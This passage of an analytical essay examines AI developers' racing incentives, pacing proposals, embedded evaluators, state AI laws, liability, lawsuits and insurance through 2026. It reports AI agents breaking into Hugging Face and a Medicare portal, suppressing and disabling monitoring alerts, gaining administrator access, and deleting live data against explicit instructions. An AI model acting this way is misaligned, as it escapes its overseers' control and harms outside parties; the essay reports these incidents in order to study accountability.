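| A continues | +0.5, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Company A does better by continuing than by pausing, whatever Company B does. If B pauses, A gains $0.5 billion by continuing but loses $1 billion by pausing. If B continues, A loses $1.5 billion by continuing and $3 billion by pausing. B has the same choice, so both continue, and each ends up $0.5 billion worse off than if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July, reporting a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

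A promise to pause doesn't solve the problem, because each company still gains $1.5 billion by breaking it. The problem would be solved if each company bore a large enough share of the harm, λ. Leaving harm aside, pausing costs a company $3 billion whatever its rival does, so each would pause without any agreement once λ exceeded 0.6, as in the original example. If λ were below 0.2, the companies would not want a joint pause, even an enforceable one. An agreement can therefore help only when λ is between 0.2 and 0.6.

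The example also assumes that a rival's accident costs a company nothing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that one developer's accident could hurt all developers. If each company lost another $0.5 billion whenever its rival continued, a joint pause would be worth $1 billion to each instead of $0.5 billion. Each would still do better by continuing, because it can't control what the other does.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes payoffs like these. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The paper accepts that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because speed raises the risk of disaster and makes opponents more likely to race too. This is a good argument about the very worst outcomes, which would also harm a company's own managers. It is less persuasive about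 a deleted database or a break-in at another company, where most of the damage falls on others.

### A race with one prize

The two-company example treats caution as all or nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be. Their model has the following assumptions:

- Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
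- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. With μ = 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

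| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in this case so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, more information generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome. If everybody's position is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to reduce safety until the rival would no longer gain by taking even more risk. When enmity (e) is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. However, when skill matters little and enmity is low, full public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing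 only about itself.

AI developers know a lot about each other because they publish test scores with almost every release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted market commentary. In the model, the leader takes the most risk when the race is close and everyone's position is public.

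However, the model has only one race and one prize, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to millions of customers year after year. The model fits better if the first company to develop AI that builds its own successor gains a lasting lead, as many people in the industry now fear.

Developers need to know that their rivals are keeping to an agreement, but given the model's result on information, news about how capable those rivals have become could make them hurry. An outside inspector could report on precautions and say little about capability. This is a compromise, because secrecy can also make it harder to build trust, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

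### Cheating, punishment and outsiders

Developers make similar choices with every new model, so a company that cheats can expect its rival to stop cooperating. In the two-company example, breaking a joint pause gains $1.5 billion once and then costs $0.5 billion in each later round, because both companies go back to continuing. Ignoring interest, keeping the pause is more profitable if the companies expect more than three further rounds. If the rival takes an extra round to notice, the cheat gains $3 billion, and the punishment has to last more than six rounds to outweigh that gain. Quick detection therefore makes cheating much less attractive. The threat of punishment doesn't work if a company thinks the next round will decide the race permanently, because it would then have no later rounds to lose.

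In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' unsafe choices reflected early momentum, their opponent's actions and fear of falling behind, as well as their attitude to risk. The result suggests that restraint in the first few rounds is especially valuable, although company executives, unlike the participants, have boards and safety teams.

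An agreement also needs to specify what triggers a pause. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated Pausing* that a developer should pause certain research whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should be notified and pause as well. This lets companies agree on the conditions before they know who will fail first. But it also gives a developer a reason to choose easy tests, and OpenAI's capability ratings gave little warning of the attack on Hugging Face.

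A third company can undo an agreement between two others to pause. If the outsider takes more than $0.5 billion of business from each company that pauses, each loses more than the $1.5 billion it would have lost by continuing. That $0.5 billion is only a quarter of L, so an agreement that leaves out even one strong competitor may not last. Google would be hard to leave out because, according to Freedom Bunker, it has launched four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November.

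### What the companies have promised

Four proposals attracted the most attention in 2026, and they differ greatly in what they ask of companies.

| Proposal | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | Done by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | It asks the US government to help develop ways to pace AI | Nobody | US steps towards an incident hotline with China |
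| Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic, to the first of three steps | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | The evaluators, who can publish | Six METR staff working at Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pledge, September | OpenAI | The same kind of access | The evaluators | Published findings from a pilot held before the pledge |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor or evaluator that each company works with | Anthropic's arrangement with METR fits the auditor requirement |

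A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatures later passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI.

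The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for mechanisms that governments and companies could use later. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, as thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says the letter argues that no single company or country can slow things down alone. This is too strong if it means that a company can't pause anything, since OpenAI had halted some training by itself that same month, but it is more plausible for a slowdown lasting many months.

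Employees risk little by signing the letter, and a chief executive who signs can go on training models as before. The letter is still useful evidence of what people with inside knowledge expect. Governments had their own reasons to want a hotline after the summer's incidents, so the hotline isn't evidence that the letter had an effect.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers improve their models more slowly. He argues that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry and could happen faster than people can understand the results. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

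His first step is to put embedded evaluators in each company. These outside safety reviewers would have access to the company's systems and records. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he considers a speed limit on recursive self-improvement only just possible and compares it to the SALT treaties, which limited US and Soviet nuclear missiles.

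Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for such research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable explanation of what a slowdown would be for. But Anthropic could also get more safety research done without waiting for anyone else, by doubling the small share of its research computing that it uses for safety.

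Infobae points out that Anthropic committed itself only to being monitored, while the steps that would slow it down depended on others. That was a fair description in September. The first step, monitoring, is still important because the two-company example shows how much depends on detecting cheating quickly.

Soon afterward, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed pacing, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect customers, but not outsiders that a model attacks during testing, such as Hugging Face.

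### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

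Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest, where an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lot of control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That concern is reasonable, since an evaluator may work for a competitor next. METR has responded by keeping its team at Anthropic separate, so that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

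Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which a regulator's examiners work inside a large bank, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. A bank regulator can also order changes, while METR's main power is to publish. Publishing may embarrass a company that breaks a public promise, but it can't make the company keep the promise.

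The evidence from OpenAI comes from a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran between 21 July and 11 August, a month before Altman's pledge. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

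Two outside reviewers found useful things in three weeks, so outside access seems well worthwhile. The terms were a weakness, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers expect more openness in future reviews. METR's terms at Anthropic are better on disclosure, and they would also let METR's staff return to a problem after Anthropic says it has solved it.

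By December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access had been only partly kept. He attributed this largely to the companies' wish to protect intellectual property. An evaluator can't fully assess how a model was trained without learning something about how to train one, so this conflict will probably persist. A developer that shared everything with METR would also take a risk that its rivals had not yet taken.

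### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed even though he had argued two weeks earlier that each company should slow down on its own. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

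Each signatory should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team should check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports.

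These are sensible measures, and the clause on hacking deals directly with what happened over the summer. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement sets up no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor, use its own tests and truthfully say it had complied.

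The accord also leaves the dilemma in place, because it sets no joint limit on training or releases. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may still reduce the harm companies cause while they carry on. It could also prepare for stronger measures, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn these steps into law.

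### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic took its own steps to slow down in the autumn, including moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes these steps as the first towards rules that Amodei wants Congress to impose on every leading developer. The rules would cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and safety standards that rise with a model's capability.

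The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay of at least six weeks helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. If the company leads its rivals by three months, a six-week delay could give up nearly half of that lead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued.

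Critics doubt that anyone can check whether Anthropic delayed training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. It also points out that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. METR's staff are better placed than outsiders to confirm the dates, but not to say what Anthropic would have done without the essay.

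Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it won't use a new frontier model for research on more capable models until 14 days after training ends. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

At first, such a wait would slow progress only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes them 20% faster, waiting 14 days sets them back a little over two days, and waiting 60 to 90 days sets them back 10 to 15. The wait would slow progress much more if AI came to do nearly all of the research. A 90-day wait would then allow at most about four generations of models a year, and a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Anthropic's version is therefore mainly a trial of the procedure.

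### China, competition law and smaller companies

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes preserving the American lead by other means to answer the objection that even a slowdown would help China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

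He estimates that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, which seems tolerable. But the extra year or two he hoped for in September is longer than the whole lead. A slowdown on that scale would need China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because it lacked chips.

These two routes can conflict. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. Strict export controls give American companies more time to be careful, but they make an invitation to cooperate look less sincere. The incident hotline is a better place to start than a speed limit, since either country can benefit from hearing about a dangerous agent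 without much trust in the other. The objection about China also has little to do with many agent incidents, because China gains almost nothing if an American company spends a month making its agent ask before it deletes a database.

An agreement to slow down could violate antitrust law, which usually bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce because customers then tend to get less and pay more. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants the US government to grant an exemption, according to Infobae. The rule makes sense here, because companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on new models might welcome an excuse to spend more slowly while they go on charging for the old ones. A narrow exemption could reduce this danger if it covered only safety standards and training limits, excluded prices, and let a government official attend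 the meetings. A law that set the same waiting period for every company would avoid the problem, because companies would not have to agree on anything.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of Argil, a smaller company that makes AI video, argues that companies with large legal teams will write the rules that apply to them and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also asks who would control the officials in charge of such powerful rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

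A company in the lead has an interest in freezing everyone's position. But the waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would restrict Anthropic long before it restricted a small video company, and it would give followers time to catch up. Audits and evaluators are a greater danger to competition because they cost a small developer proportionally more, and that danger would grow if Congress later extended the rules to weaker models. Karpf is right about self-regulation, and Amodei agrees, writing in his November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

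The strongest practical objection is that Trump rejected a slowdown in September on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Companies can take Amodei's first step without him, but an antitrust exemption and an agreement with China both need the government's support. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The Trump administration has nevertheless slowed individual companies. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). The government can therefore hold back a model it considers dangerous enough. But when it stops one developer at a time, that developer's customers can go to a rival, which a joint pause would prevent.

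## Laws, liability and insurance

A government can influence a developer's decision without ordering it to stop, by making the company report its incidents, fining it, or letting the people it harms claim compensation. Each of these can raise λ, the share of the harm that falls on the company. By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws on the most capable models. The largest state fines are tiny compared with developers' revenue, and most of the year's incidents probably fell outside the reporting rules.

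### What developers have to report

California's law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

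- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

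A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes their safety promises legally binding, but they can still change a promise if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore did not stop Anthropic in February from dropping its pledge to pause. The law may encourage companies to promise less, since they can now be fined for breaking a promise.

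New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois penalties in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and New York's come from the governor's announcement when she signed the act in December 2025.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting | Highest penalty |
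|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

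From January 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an independent firm. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each failure, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The White House Accord also calls for outside auditors, but Illinois can fine a company that doesn't hire one. The Illinois auditor judges a company largely against the company's own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

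The deadlines in California and Illinois start when the developer learns of an incident, not when the agent acts, so they would not have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI did not know that its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

### Whether the 2026 incidents counted

The attack on Hugging Face probably did not have to be reported in California. It isn't known to have injured anybody or caused close to $1 billion of damage, which rules out the first three triggers. *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025) said companies would have to report autonomous cyberattacks, but the law requires this only when the harm is catastrophic or the model also deceived its developer. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty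 from $10 million.

Deception is the trigger most likely to apply. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively and outside a test, the trigger would still apply only if their behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did, and had an obvious interest in concluding that it did not.

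The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property and violations of fundamental rights. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when many of the break-ins happened. The exclusion may not fully cover the attack on Hugging Face because, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, one of the two models involved had already been released.

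Outsiders can't check whether any developer filed a report in California, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. Developers disclosed many incidents publicly, but the attorney general still seems to have had incomplete information. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI only "recently admitted" losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

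Better reporting would raise λ, though probably not by enough to change the decision. In the earlier example about silence, a 20% chance of the public finding out reduced λ from 0.3 to 0.18. If a reporting law raised that chance to 80%, λ would rise to 0.27 and delay would be worth $1.35 billion to the company instead of $0.9 billion, but it would still cost $3 billion. A confidential report would raise λ less, because customers would never see it.

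The legislators behind the three state laws evidently didn't think their laws were enough. In September they asked developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI, with independent verification, because they expected the technology to move faster than governments. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they wanted the framework to supplement government action, not replace it.

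### How large a fine would have to be

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The largest fine for a single violation is therefore equal to about eight minutes of the company's revenue in California and less than half an hour of it in Illinois.

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, is much larger. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, it would be about $2 billion. However, the EU uses revenue from the preceding financial year, which lowers the maximum for a fast-growing company. OpenAI's run rate only passed $20 billion in 2025, so a fine imposed on it in 2026 would probably be below $600 million.

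Even a $2 billion fine might not be enough to make a developer wait. In the original example, the company values delay at $1.5 billion less than going ahead, and delay lowers the probability of serious harm by 0.1. If the company were certain to pay a fine for causing that harm, a $2 billion fine would add only $200 million to the value of delay. The fine would have to be $15 billion to make up the full difference.

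A smaller fine could deter developers from concealing incidents. In the earlier example, announcing an incident cost a developer $500 million, and a concealed incident had a 20% chance of becoming public. A $2 billion fine for concealment would make the expected cost of concealing the incident equal to the cost of announcing it. California's $1 million fine would add $200,000 to the expected cost of concealment.

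Lawsuits have produced much larger payments than these state laws allow. In August 2026 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, worth up to about $18.59 billion. The resulting third-quarter charge of $9.89 billion equaled two weeks of revenue and cut Meta's operating income from $22.9 billion to $13 billion.

Meta could still afford to keep investing, and it raised the bottom of its range for capital spending on the day it reported the charge. The payment also came long after the conduct. Dozens of states had sued in 2023 over features that were already years old. If a manager thinks a launch has a 25% chance of leading to a $10 billion penalty in eight years, and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, the expected cost today is about $1.2 billion. The manager may also have left the company before the penalty is due.

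### What an injured stranger can claim

Negligence law makes a company pay for harm that it causes by not taking reasonable care. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. This is the decision rule with λ set to 1. In the example, delay costs the developer $3 billion and prevents $5 billion of harm on average, so a developer that went ahead would be negligent by this test. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would wait.

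In practice, negligence law makes companies pay for much less than that. The victim has to discover who was responsible and prove that carelessness caused the loss. When nobody was injured and no property was damaged, American courts also often refuse to compensate a purely financial loss if the victim had no contract with the company. The car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic, so they might struggle to make either company pay for lost bookings.

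Product liability is easier on victims in some ways, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, and bystanders can claim as well as customers. But the American rules mainly cover injuries and physical damage, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The rules are even harder to apply to an experimental model that the developer never sold.

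New EU product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, explicitly cover software. They also cover destroyed data, unless the victim used it even partly for work. Only individuals can claim, so someone whose family photos an agent deleted could use these rules, but a hacked company could not.

Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at the fees paid over the previous year and exclude lost profits. A business that pays $2,400 a year for an agent and loses $500,000 of work could then recover at most $2,400. Customers can still negotiate, keep backups or buy from someone else.

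The contract's liability cap doesn't apply to a third party that never signed it. But the third party also can't rely on the seller's promises to its customers, so it needs another legal basis for its claim. For many break-ins, this means the person who had the least say over the risk faces an expensive and uncertain lawsuit.

In California, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to a lawsuit described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). But the victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including who was at fault.

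Assigning liability can be difficult when several companies contributed to an incident. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) distinguishes the developer that sets an agent's default behaviour, the deployer that gives it credentials, and the user who makes the request. The agent at PocketOS broke its written safety rules, but PocketOS and its host, Railway, had also left it able to delete live data. A court would have to divide the blame among at least three companies before awarding damages.

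### Inquiries by the FTC and the Senate

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he will resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he holds the job. In a speech on 25 September, he argued that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the records later showed it had followed instructions. He also suggested that the FTC's existing powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, according to Brinsa. That would matter for incidents like Google's, which became public only after a newspaper found out.

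Ferguson's factual claim is too broad, since the agents at PocketOS and Replit both broke explicit instructions. But his legal point doesn't depend on that claim. A company chose to build or connect the agent and decided what it could reach, so the agent's disobedience is a poor reason to excuse the company. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar objection in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She argues that calling an agent "rogue" confuses autonomy with faulty incentives on a task that people assigned.

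Ferguson has also argued for limits on developers' liability. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI could write fake customer reviews. He thought a company should be liable for a tool with lawful uses only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would break the law with it. That standard would protect a developer whose customer misuses an ordinary product, but it would offer much less protection to one whose agents break into other companies during the developer's own tests, especially after similar incidents have become public.

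### The lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The complaint says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's critical systems.

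OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The claim suits these incidents because the state can sue on behalf of everyone at risk, without waiting for each victim to find out and hire a lawyer. California argues in its complaint that outsiders shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. It is in effect asking the court to raise λ in the decision rule.

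California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI companies would owe $400,000 together. If it counted one for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion.

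California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices. A court order could affect OpenAI's decisions more than a small penalty, because violating it would put the company in contempt of court. But the state has reasons to want OpenAI to keep growing. Investment in AI companies helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, and half of that investment is linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That makes the lawsuit more striking, but a settlement that leaves the business intact would suit both sides.

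Four nonprofits went further on 12 November and asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. They also rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

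Such an order would force the five companies to pause together, and they would not need an antitrust exemption. But the lawsuit is unlikely to succeed, because a judge would have to halt much of an industry under a general business law, largely over harm that has not happened yet. Even if it did, foreign competitors could continue.

Florida made a narrower request in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The state had sued the company in June over harm to ChatGPT users. OpenAI responded to the request that it had paused training its most capable models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A pause can evidently help a company in court as well as reduce danger. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's effects on users. They want a court to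 bar self-improving models that OpenAI can't keep aligned with human values.

States and advocacy groups brought these cases, not the organisations that agents broke into. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration after the attack. Many victims lost little, and some learned of the break-in only when the developer told them, so a private lawsuit would rarely be worth the expense.

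The lawsuits may also discourage companies from being frank. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The nonprofits used its statements this way about two weeks later. It is reasonable to hold companies to what they say about danger, but if courts punish those that warn more than those that stay silent, the public will hear fewer warnings. A legal duty to disclose helps because it also applies to companies that would rather say nothing.

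### How insurance could reward caution

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare accident into a cost that a finance department sees every year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 4% chance each year of an incident for which it would owe $500 million. The average cost is $20 million a year. An insurer that adds half for expenses and profit would charge $30 million. If better monitoring reduces the chance to 1%, the premium falls to $7.5 million. Monitoring that costs $10 million would pay for itself in the first year.

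An insurer can refuse to pay for certain accidents or require particular controls before it offers cover. For AI agents, it might require independent backups, narrow permissions and a delay before an agent deletes data. Because the insurer sees claims from many companies, it may notice that a control works before any one customer could.

Insurance does not make a company legally responsible for more harm. If people the company harms can't recover their losses in court, the insurer has no reason to include those losses in the premium. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. It works well only if the insurer can check how the company behaves and set the premium accordingly.

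Some insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose liability policy contains such an exclusion may have to pay for an agent's mistakes itself. That would give the business a stronger reason to be careful, but people the agent harmed might not be compensated if the business went bankrupt.

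Insurers find agents difficult to insure partly because many customers use the same model. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never have more than 130, so it needs roughly $130 million to cover them. If one fault in the model causes all the losses at once, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has to pay $10 billion in one year out of 100.

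Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses greater than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover, according to Nolan. Insurers also have very little history from which to estimate the risk of such an event, and a developer has little reason to buy cover for more than the company is worth. Insurance is therefore more useful for deleted databases and ordinary break-ins than for the disasters that worry Anthropic most.

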